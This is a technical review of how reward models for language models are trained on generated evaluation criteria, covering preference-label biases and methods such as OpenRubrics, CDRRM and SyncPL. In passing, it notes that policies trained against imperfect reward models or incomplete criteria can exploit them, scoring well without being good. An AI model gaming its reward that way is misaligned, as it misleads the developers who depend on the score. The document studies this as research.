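# Training Reward Models on Generated Evaluation Criteria

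## Reward models, preference labels and evaluation criteria

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give better ones or pick the best of several. It stands in for human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to use at every step of training. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer that a person preferred. The label does not include a reason for the preference, and in a growing body of work, researchers try to supply one. They have a language model write explicit criteria for a good answer, find out which criteria lead to correct judgments, and train the reward model on the results.

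### How a scalar reward model works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Human labelers first write example answers, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Labelers then rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model, called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy optimized too strongly against an imperfect reward model produces answers that score well without being good.

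The reward model in that project learned from about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons, so no reward model could match every label.

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the scores to the labels:

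P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives answer a a score of 2.0 and answer b a score of 0.5. It then predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers a, because sigmoid(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If the person chose a, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the person chose b, the loss is 1.70 and a much larger update raises b's score relative to a's.

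The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. The difference is called the margin, and it measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

### What the label leaves out

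A person may prefer an answer for its accuracy, politeness or tidy headings, but the label is the same in each case. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes human preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". Any feature that is more common in preferred answers can therefore raise the reward model's score, even if it is unrelated to quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced preferences for features such as list formatting and technical jargon from the data to the models. In 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the dataset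 and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across five features, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with the reward models' preference (+0.36).

The result is less worrying for lists than for the other features, because people liked the lists too. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Training a policy can make such a bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

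Cleaning the training data helps reduce a reward model's bias toward long answers, but it can create a bias against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct one and a padded correct one (about 184, 171 and 477 words on average). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, favoured the short answers and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a long correct one.

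### Generative reward models and criteria

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its evaluation before giving a score or verdict. The simplest kind needs no additional training. A developer gives an ordinary language model the prompt, the two answers and instructions on how to judge them. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model matched the preference labels in 52.25% of pairs when it gave only a verdict, barely better than chance, and in 67.75% when it reasoned in writing first. Scalar reward models trained on the same kind of data reached about 73 to 74%, but a fair comparison would require training the judge too.

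Written reasoning does not guarantee a sound judgment. A judge choosing between only two verdicts can often be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judges trained only on whether the verdict is correct learn to guess it without a sound critique. Judges that write out their reasoning also have biases. The three commercial models Bharadwaj tested preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were split evenly.

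Criteria are an attempt to pin the judge down. A criterion is one written statement of what a good answer to a given prompt must do or be. Take a prompt from the same study: "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer names a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress in a single plain sentence. Another makes much the same points in a long sentence about aerobic activity and cortisol levels. A set of criteria for the prompt might be:

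1. The answer names at least three distinct benefits.
2. Each benefit has medical support.
3. A reader without medical training can follow it.
4. It contains no padding.

Both answers meet the first two criteria, and the plain one does better on the other two. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can now point to the criterion they dispute. They might argue, for example, that the user wanted detail and the fourth criterion should be dropped. The verdict also depends heavily on which criteria are chosen. If "explains how each benefit comes about" replaced the last two, the longer answer would have the stronger case.

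*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, from principles, which are qualities the user did not spell out. The four criteria above are principles. If the user had asked for one sentence, "is one sentence long" would be a hard rule.

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that judges using explicit criteria are slow because they generate text, whereas a scalar model computes a number. Explicit criteria also allow a new kind of reward hacking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy may exploit whatever an incomplete set of criteria omits.

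Most papers call the criteria a "rubric", a term that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace to educational measurement. The word has two uses. Liu and colleagues use it for the whole collection of criteria for one prompt. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, use it for the text that explains how to score an answer from 1 to 5 on a single criterion. A rubric of this second kind for readability might reserve a 5 for everyday language and a 1 for unexplained clinical terms. "Criteria set" is a clearer name for the collection, and "scoring guide" for the instructions on one criterion.

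Two roles go with these objects. The criteria generator writes the criteria and the judge applies them to answers. One model can fill both.

### Earlier work: principles and critiques

Researchers used written standards to train language models before anyone generated standards for each prompt. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a list of general principles, the "constitution". A language model used these principles to revise answers and choose between them, and its choices replaced human labels on harmlessness. The principles were the same for every prompt, and nobody selected them by checking which ones led to correct verdicts on individual pairs of answers.

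In 2024 researchers began to use model-written evaluations in reward-model training. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each answer, appended it to the answer, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. Training on 5,000 preference pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so they estimated that one good critique is worth about 40 plain pairs. This estimate depends heavily on which model writes the critiques. Critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy when the reward model started from a base model of the same size. Critiques also helped little, and often hurt, when the starting model had already been trained on a lot of preference data.

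Ye's best results relied on a stronger model as the critic. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did not use one in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their model wrote several critiques of each answer, each with a score, and they kept only the critiques whose scores agreed with the human label. Accuracy rose by 3.7 to 7.3% over standard reward models and untrained judges. The work on criteria adopted the same test, called label consistency, in which a criteria set passes if a judge using it reaches the same verdict as the human label.

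### Three ways to train on the result

Researchers repeatedly use three methods to make a model produce more of the outputs they know were good. These outputs may be answers, judgments or criteria.

**Rejection sampling fine-tuning** is the simplest method. The model produces many outputs, a test removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-word prediction. For a judge, the usual test is whether the verdict matches the label. Discarding the failures can be a serious waste. In Mahan's experiment, the Llama judge scored 67.4% after this training, no better than before.

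**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** learns from pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but in place of a reward model's score r(y) it uses

β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to text y after input x, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model that training started from. The constant β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. Mahan and colleagues applied DPO to pairs of reasoning that led to the right verdict and reasoning that led to the wrong one, which brought the same judge to 73.9%, level with the scalar models.

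**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs from the model for each prompt and gives each output a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes outputs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. For example, if correct judgments earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, and only one of four is correct, the correct judgment gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every value is zero, so the model can't learn from the group which judgment to prefer. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO samples new outputs from the model as it changes during training.

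### The general benchmarks

Researchers mostly judge reward models by preference accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the model picks the answer that the label prefers. Guessing gives 50%. Four benchmarks appear throughout this literature:

- **RewardBench** tests the choice between two answers on 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat (where the worse answer often looks appealing), safety, and reasoning.
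- **RewardBench 2** is a harder successor that mostly requires picking the one good answer out of four, on subjects such as factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instruction following, so that guessing gives only 25%.
- **RM-Bench** tests whether a reward model notices small errors of content and resists style, and its hard part, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses as a test of bias, sets style against quality.
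- **JudgeBench** tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

### The steps of the task

Training a reward model on generated criteria involves the following steps, though individual methods skip or merge some of them.

1. A criteria generator writes criteria for a prompt, either from the prompt alone or with the preferred and rejected answers in view.
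2. Researchers work out which criteria lead a judge to the correct verdict, and discard or demote the rest.
3. They train the generator, the judge or both on that finding.
4. The judge applies the criteria to new answers, and a rule combines its judgments into one score or verdict.
5. Researchers measure the quality of the criteria themselves, compare the reward model with a scalar one trained directly on the labels, and test whether a policy trained on its verdicts improves.

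## Writing criteria from preference pairs and filtering them

Researchers first have to decide whether to give the criteria generator the prompt alone, the prompt with both answers, or the prompt with both answers and the label. Extra information helps the generator find criteria that separate the two answers, but it also makes the generator more likely to write criteria that apply to few other answers.

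### What the criteria generator may see

A generator that sees only the prompt cannot tailor its criteria to a particular answer. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) instructs the generator to write at least three non-overlapping criteria that a judge can check one at a time, and forbids it to inspect candidate answers or speculate about them. Such criteria apply to every answer to the prompt, so a developer can generate them once and reuse them. But they may miss the difference that matters between two answers. For the question about the health benefits of exercise, "names at least three distinct benefits" is an obvious criterion, but the plain answer and the technical one both meet it. A generator that has read neither answer is less likely to produce a criterion about whether a reader without medical training could follow the answer.

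Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested whether a language model writes better checklists when it sees answers first. In one condition, the model turned each instruction directly into a checklist of yes/no questions. In the other, it first read several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. The researchers rated the checklists for 50 instructions by hand and preferred the answer-based ones in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. The biggest difference was in atomicity, meaning that each item tests only one thing, where the answer-based checklists scored 90 against 68. GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions in the test set and also preferred the answer-based ones overall. But the researchers scored these as more comprehensive than the direct ones (82 against 74),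 while GPT-4o scored them as less comprehensive (65 against 69). Both found them slightly less "natural", meaning that the items followed less clearly from the instruction.

Some generators also receive a model answer or background text. The prompt in *Rubricon* (2026) can include an expert's answer, with a warning that other good answers must still pass. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test on medical questions in which RubricHub had access to a background text containing much of the information needed to tell correct answers from false ones. RubricHub wrote about 29 criteria per question, while the OpenRubrics generator wrote about eight, and RubricHub's were far more specific because of the text. Judging then consisted largely of comparing each answer with that text, and it worked only slightly better than an automatic check of whether the text supported the answer. The researchers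 expect weaker results where no such text exists.

The generator uses the label to decide which differences to look for, but the reason it gives for the preference may not be the person's. Suppose a careless labeler chose the technical answer about exercise. Given that label, the generator can write "explains how each benefit comes about", which sounds sensible but justifies a mistake. Labelers disagree often enough for such mistakes to matter.

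In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by showing the generator both answers without the label. Their prompt forbids it to assume a winner "based on any label". However, the prompt's output form already has "A" filled in as the expected winner, so the label may not be completely hidden. Even if it were, the generator could still tailor criteria to the two answers.

### How OpenRubrics builds its criteria

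OpenRubrics, which first appeared in October 2025, is a dataset of about 35,600 examples. Liu and colleagues give its generator each full example, including the label, when building the training data, but only the prompt afterwards.

The labels come from existing datasets, and many are not direct human judgments. For the science and medicine questions, several language models wrote answers and two existing reward models ranked them, so any bias in those reward models can pass into the criteria that explain their rankings. For one set of instruction-following prompts, programs checked which answers met all the requirements.

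GPT-4.1-Mini writes the criteria from a prompt and its answers, sorted from best to worst. It first extracts the hard rules from the prompt. It then notes concrete differences between the better and worse answers and turns each difference into a general principle. The instructions give an example in which the better answer correctly called Zeus a myth. The final criteria cannot include that observation, because principles that mention specific facts, names or topics are invalid. The model would have to write something like "the response is factually accurate" instead. This makes the criteria usable for other answers, but the judge then has to work out which facts are right.

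**Filtering.** A judge then applies the criteria to every pair of answers, and the criteria must pass a test of label consistency:

(pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label) / (all pairs) ≥ 0.5

Four ranked answers give six pairs. If the judge gets four of them right, the criteria score 0.67 and pass. The dataset keeps the criteria for those four pairs and drops the other two pairs. If the judge gets only two right, the criteria score 0.33 and are dropped for all six pairs, including the two it judged correctly.

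The threshold is low. A judge that guessed at random on each of the six pairs would get at least three right about 66% of the time. For many prompts the dataset uses only the best and worst answers, which make a single pair, so a random guess passes half the time. A strong judge may also pick the right answer without needing the criteria, and they still pass the filter. Since the filter tests the whole set at once, useless criteria can pass alongside good ones.

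According to the text, the same model writes and checks the criteria, but the paper's list of settings gives Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the checker. A checker from a different developer would make the check somewhat more independent, because it would be less likely to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the criteria.

**Training.** The surviving examples train two copies of Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first copy becomes the criteria generator. It learns by next-word prediction to reproduce the criteria set R from the prompt x alone, and its training loss is

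−Σ log p(Rₜ | x, R₍<ₜ₎)

where Rₜ is the next piece of text in the criteria and R₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The second copy becomes the judge, which learns to give the right verdict from the prompt, both answers and the criteria. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

The trained generator has to predict from the prompt which qualities usually separate good answers from bad ones. It cannot justify a verdict after the fact, because it is not given the answers or the label. It can still reproduce poor reasons from its training data. If GPT-4.1-Mini often explained a preference for long answers with a criterion requiring "thorough detail", the trained generator may write the same criterion for new prompts.

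### Rubric-RM as a judge

Liu and colleagues compared Rubric-RM with other generative reward models on ten sets of preference pairs, about half of which test instruction following. They also timed most of the models on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Average accuracy (%) | Time for 100 prompts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write criteria and judge | 57.7 | – |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 53.8 | 26 |
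| RRM-7B | 57.8 | 203 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 59.4 | 171 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 61.7 | 260 |
| RM-R1-14B (Qwen version) | 69.9 | 323 |
| RM-R1-14B (DeepSeek version) | 71.7 | 382 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 | 131 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, majority of five votes | 73.0 | – |

Training raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy by 12.4 points, from 57.7% to 70.1%. The researchers credit the contrastive criteria and the filter, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The trained system differs from the prompted one in its generator, its judge and its training data, so the judge might have improved almost as much with unfiltered criteria. On medical questions, where the researchers used criteria from the scientific part of the dataset, accuracy rose more, from 51.8% to 68.3%.

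The effect of criteria is clearer in a comparison without any training. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% when GPT-4.1-Mini wrote criteria for it. Nearly half of that gain came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6% with the criteria. Criteria seem to help most when the prompt contains requirements that a judge might overlook, and they can reduce accuracy when it does not.

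In one example of this pattern from the paper, the prompt asks for a description of a vivid character in "fewer than two paragraphs". The first answer is a single paragraph. The second starts well, then breaks off into a multiple-choice question and runs past the limit. Two other reward models chose the second answer because it seemed more detailed or vivid, and one wrongly judged both answers to be within the limit. Rubric-RM's generator wrote three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles. Its judge identified the limit as the easiest requirement to verify, found that the second answer broke it, and chose the first.

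In another example, the prompt asks whether capturing carbon from the air is a significant financial venture, and requires a recent quotation with its publication date. Two versions of RM-R1 rejected the better answer for lacking a date, although the answer gave one. Rubric-RM had one hard rule for the date and another for taking a clear position, and chose correctly. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore show how criteria can help but not how often they do.

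Rubric-RM is faster than most of the other models even though it runs two models in turn, because its criteria are short and its judge reasons briefly. JudgeLRM-7B is five times faster but much less accurate. The time for Rubric-RM does not include voting, which requires five runs of the judge. A developer who compares many answers to the same prompt can save time by generating the criteria once and reusing them. Liu and colleagues also used Rubric-RM's verdicts to train policies, which improved at following instructions.

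### How many criteria, and how specific

Trying to cover everything produces long lists of criteria. In the datasets that Liu, Yan and colleagues examined for CDRRM, most examples had at least seven. To test whether all of them were necessary, the researchers randomly deleted a few criteria from each training example and retrained the reward model. Accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of the original 95.65%.

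They concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. The result could also mean that the criteria had little effect on the judge's decisions. Deleting one or two of seven criteria leaves most of the set intact, and with accuracy near 96%, most of the pairs may have been easy to judge. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some criteria are unnecessary, but weaker evidence that short sets are better.

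CDRRM, published in March 2026, produces shorter sets of rules by splitting the work into two steps. First, a large language model examines each answer separately. It picks the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, format, safety and conciseness, and records whether the answer passes or fails on each. It must support each failure with a quotation from the answer and identify the requirement the answer breaks. Second, the model reads the findings for both answers and writes as few rules as it can to tell the answers apart. Each rule must be atomic, so that a judge can mark a single answer as passing or failing it. A filter then removes the sets that fail a label-consistency check.

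The researchers trained a criteria generator on 3,000 of these examples and gave its criteria to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. Across three benchmarks (RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations), the judge's average accuracy was 76.4% without criteria, 79.0% with criteria from a generator trained without the first step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's criteria. The difference was greatest on RM-Bench, where the corresponding scores were 74.7%, 75.0% and 86.1%. The average with CDRRM's criteria varied little with the amount of training data, from 85.6% with 1,000 examples to 86.0% with 12,000.

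These gains depend on a weak starting point. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 86.9% on RM-Bench without criteria, slightly more than CDRRM's untrained judge scores with them. The setups differ, and CDRRM's judging prompt turns off the model's extended reasoning, so the criteria may partly make up for reasoning the judge would otherwise have done. CDRRM's comparison with Rubric-RM is also uncertain. It lists Rubric-RM at 62.2% on all of RM-Bench, but the OpenRubrics paper reports a score only for the benchmark's chat questions.

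The examples in the paper suggest that the content of criteria matters more than their number. In one example, the task is to write a C++ function named "int_to_mini_romank". A judge without criteria took the final "k" for a typing error and preferred an answer that left it out. One-step criteria required correct numerals and valid code, which both answers provided. CDRRM's first rule required the exact name, which ruled out the answer without the "k".

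A geometry problem shows how specific a criterion sometimes has to be. Four circles of radius r surround a circle of radius 1, each touching its neighbours and the middle circle, and the centres of the four circles form a square. Half the square's diagonal equals both r√2 and 1 + r, so r = 1 + √2. The wrong answer stated these distances correctly but used an impossible triangle. One-step criteria required only the right distances and algebra without errors, and the judge found that both answers met them. CDRRM's criteria required a valid triangle and the final value 1 + √2. That value identifies the right answer, but only because the generator has already solved the problem. A generator that gets the mathematics wrong could write a criterion that rejects every correct answer. OpenRubrics prevents this by banning specific facts from its principles, but this makes its criteria vaguer.

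Seeing both answers can also produce rules that the prompt does not support. Another request was for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete paragraph, and the other was a long report with headings, which stopped mid-sentence. CDRRM's first rule, that the summary must be complete, is fair. The second prohibits headings and bullet points that the user did not request, although many good executive summaries have them. This rule correctly favours the complete paragraph here, but it would unfairly penalise a complete summary with headings.

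Even after training, CDRRM's generator needs to see both answers, so a developer has to generate new criteria for each comparison instead of storing one set per prompt. Two comparisons for the same prompt may follow different standards, which makes it harder to rank several answers consistently.

### Merging criteria into a general set

Another approach is to write criteria for a small number of pairs and merge them into one set that applies to every prompt. Xie and colleagues did this for text. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain the label, a judge tests them, and the model revises any that fail, up to ten times. The researchers then convert each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pick a varied selection by maximising a quantity called the coding rate:

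C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here E is a matrix whose columns are the n vectors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.5. The determinant (det) grows as the vectors' directions become more different. For vectors of length 1, two completely unrelated criteria have a coding rate of 1.10, while two identical ones have a rate of 0.80, the same as a single criterion. Adding a duplicate to the unrelated pair lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because n rises and the duplicate adds no new direction. The selection stops when new criteria no longer raise the rate enough.

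In their experiment this happened after 70 preference pairs and left about 60 criteria, which a language model grouped under five headings. With a Qwen3-32B judge, the finished set reached 82.3% on RewardBench 2. The same criteria without headings gave 81.1%, and a random selection of criteria gave 79.1%. Checking each revision against the label added little on this benchmark, since revising without the check gave 82.0%. The check helped more on RM-Bench, raising accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1%.

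*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) adapts the approach to image generation and editing. A model that reads both text and images writes five candidate criteria sets for each labelled pair of images, explaining why people preferred one of them. A separate model call tests whether each set leads to the right verdict, and failed sets get up to five revisions. About 87% pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% fail every time. The high pass rate is weak evidence of quality, because the generator was given the verdict that its criteria had to support.

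A language model then merges the surviving sets into one general set per task, using as few as 100 pairs. The set for image generation has ten themes, such as lighting, anatomy and legible text, each with several points to check. On HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences between images, this set raised the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL-8B judge from 67.2% to 70.2%. Criteria from the weaker Qwen model also helped a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in a separate test scored 75.9% without criteria, 77.5% with Qwen's set and 79.2% with its own.

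Writing more candidate sets per pair raised the Qwen judge's accuracy from 69.8% with one set to 74.4% with twenty. The sets were counted before merging, so this result does not conflict with CDRRM's case for short sets.

General criteria did little to stop the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, from favouring whichever image came first. Without criteria, it was right on 84.5% of pairs in their original order but only 49.9% when the researchers swapped the images. General criteria narrowed this gap from 34.6 points to 31.6. The gap fell to 10.3 points when the instructions for writing the criteria included examples of human preferences with reasons.

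A general set can be used on new prompts without generating criteria for each one. But it cannot include requirements that appear in only one prompt, such as a paragraph limit or an unusual function name. The judge has to find those in the prompt itself, and judges without criteria missed such details in the OpenRubrics and CDRRM examples.

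## Ranking criteria by score margin: the SyncPL method

SyncPL (Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning) ranks criteria individually, whereas the filters in OpenRubrics and CDRRM accept or reject a whole set at once. Liang and colleagues, who presented SyncPL at the ACL conference in July 2025, have a judge score both answers several times under each criterion. They rank the criteria by the gap between the two answers' scores, then train the model to write the highest-ranked ones first, which, if it works, lets one well-chosen criterion replace ten.

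### Preference as a weighted sum

The method starts from a simple model of preference, in which a person's overall preference between answers a and b is the sum of their preferences on separate criteria:

R(x, a, b) = α₁ · R̂(x, a, b, c₁) + α₂ · R̂(x, a, b, c₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, R̂ measures how much better a is than b on criterion c, and the weight α is how much that criterion matters to the person. The label in a preference pair shows only which answer is better in total. Liang and colleagues conclude that the weights are impossible to obtain.

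That claim is too strong when the criteria are the same for every prompt. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses a language model to score every answer on one fixed list of features, then fits a logistic regression on the score differences between preferred and rejected answers to give each feature a weight. SyncPL can't do this because it writes new criteria for each prompt. A criterion such as "A reader without medical training can follow it" might appear in only one example, which is too little data to estimate its weight.

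Adding up the criteria also assumes that strength on one criterion can always make up for weakness on another, so an answer about exercise could be clear enough to offset a false medical claim. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when evaluators do not combine criteria linearly, methods that assume they do can be badly wrong about rankings and about which criteria matter most. In its real-world datasets, no function of the criterion scores could explain a large part of the variation in evaluators' judgments.

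Liang and colleagues look for a single critical criterion whose verdict matches the overall preference, instead of estimating weights. If all the weights are positive, there is always at least one, since the total cannot favour a unless some criterion does. Finding it is difficult because a large difference in scores does not mean that a criterion matters much. Suppose two criteria each favour a by 1 point, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and another favours b by 2 points, with a weight of 0.1. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the person prefers a. But SyncPL would rank the criterion that favours b first, because it has the largest score difference.

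### The trial that motivated the method

Liang and colleagues first tested an untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge on the chat and reasoning parts of RewardBench. They had the model judge each pair under one to nine criteria and combined the results. Accuracy rose with the number of criteria, by as much as 11.63% on reasoning.

Part of that gain may come from combining more judgments, whatever the criteria. Mahan and colleagues found that a plain majority vote over 32 judgments also raises accuracy. The SyncPL trial compared its combined judgments with a single ordinary judgment, so it does not separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of voting.

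Liang and colleagues then had the model write evaluations for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and fine-tuned it on the ones that passed rejection sampling, but its accuracy went down. They blame "compounding errors", meaning that an early mistake carries through the rest of an evaluation. If the verdict is still right by luck, training reinforces the mistake. SyncPL is meant to evaluate the intermediate steps without human labels. They prefer this to reinforcement learning on the final verdict alone, which they expect to fail with small models that rarely produce a good evaluation by chance.

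### Building the tree

The steps of the evaluation come from the same group's earlier system. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fennec*, had GPT-4 write up to five criteria per prompt, a scoring guide for each criterion, and then judgments based on them. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate all three steps, but nothing told it which criteria were most useful. SyncPL samples several alternatives along the way and compares them:

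1. The model writes a list of ten criteria from the prompt alone.
2. For each criterion, it writes two scoring guides.
3. Under each guide, it judges the pair of answers twice. Each judgment gives both answers a score from 1 to 5, with an analysis and a comparison.

Each criterion therefore has two guides and four judgments, so a full example with ten criteria takes (2 + 4) × 10 = 60 generations, in addition to generating the list of criteria. These form a tree with the prompt at the root and the judgments at the leaves. SyncPL uses the four judgments under each criterion to estimate how useful that criterion is.

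Sixty generations per example take a lot of compute, which Liang and colleagues reduce in two ways. For rejection sampling fine-tuning, they expand only one criterion per prompt, which makes data generation nearly ten times faster. For DPO, they expand all ten but use only the examples on which the starting model and the fine-tuned model disagree, which removes about 70% of the data.

### The two rules and the training pairs

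SyncPL ranks criteria by margin, largest first. The margin is |R̂ₐ − R̂_b|, the absolute difference between the two answers' scores. Liang and colleagues reason that a large margin shows that the judge is confident.

The **consistency rule** takes the majority verdict among the four judgments under a criterion and treats any judgment that disagrees with it as a probable error.

The two rules yield a chosen and a rejected text at every level of the tree:

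| Level | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The ten criteria, reordered with the largest margins first | The same ten criteria in their original order |
| Scoring guide | A guide that leads to consistent judgments with a large margin | A guide that leads to conflicting judgments |
| Judgment | A consistent judgment with a large margin | An inconsistent judgment |

The paper gives no rule for when the four judgments split two against two, leaving no majority. It also does not specify how to combine the four margins into the one number that ranks a criterion.

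Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses only the chosen texts. DPO then uses both. For the criteria, its loss is the following, averaged over the examples:

L = −log sigmoid(β · log[π(c⁺ | x) / π_ref(c⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(c⁻ | x) / π_ref(c⁻ | x)])

Here c⁺ is the reordered list and c⁻ the original one. The reference model π_ref is typically the model after rejection sampling fine-tuning, and β is 0.1. The model being trained starts out identical to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the reordered list by 5 and lowers that of the original by 5, the difference is 10, which β scales down to 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

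The loss depends only on that difference. It would also fall to 0.31 if the log-probability of the reordered list dropped by 2 and that of the original by 12, although the model would then be less likely to write the list it was supposed to learn. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and proves that it arises when the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected texts are similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers on its test set. It is unclear how much SyncPL suffers from this problem. Its two lists contain the same ten criteria, but *Unintentional Unalignment* found that the number of edits separating two texts is a poor predictor of displacement.

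The pair of lists also limits the model to learning how to order criteria, so a bad criterion may move down the list but will not be removed.

### What the margin cannot show

Take the question about the health benefits of exercise again, and suppose the label prefers the plain answer to the technical one. A judge might give these scores under three of the criteria, with the plain answer's score first:

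| Criterion | Scores in four judgments | Average difference in favour of the plain answer | Absolute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lay reader can follow it | 5–2, 5–2, 4–1, 5–2 | +3 | 3 |
| It names at least three benefits | 4–3, 4–3, 3–4, 4–2 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| It explains how each benefit comes about | 2–5, 2–5, 1–4, 2–5 | −3 | 3 |

All four judgments under the lay-reader criterion favour the plain answer, which agrees with the label. All four under the criterion about how benefits come about favour the technical answer, which contradicts the label. Both criteria have a margin of 3, so the ranking rule ties them for first place. The consistency rule flags neither, because neither has a dissenting judgment. It flags only the 3–4 judgment under the criterion about three benefits.

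In rejection sampling, Liang and colleagues use the human label to separate them, keeping only judgments that match both the label and the majority verdict. This removes the dissenting 3–4 judgment and all four judgments under the criterion about how benefits come about, and keeps the other seven.

The paper doesn't make clear whether DPO has the same protection. It refers in general terms to using the label together with the rules, but its formula for ranking criteria contains only the absolute margin, and the reordered list includes all ten criteria. Its rule for choosing scoring guides and judgments for DPO requires consistency and a large margin but doesn't mention the label. If the ranking doesn't use the label, DPO could train the model to put a misleading criterion first.

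One of the paper's error cases shows how this could happen. The user asked for a sentence in which every other letter is a capital. One answer, "A gIaNt SpIdEr BlOcKs YoUr PaTh", was right, and the other put whole words in capitals. On a criterion about following the user's guide, the judge gave the right answer 1 and the wrong one 5, the largest possible margin in the wrong direction. The judge repeated the mistake on a separate criterion about capitalization, so checking whether the criteria agreed would not have revealed it either.

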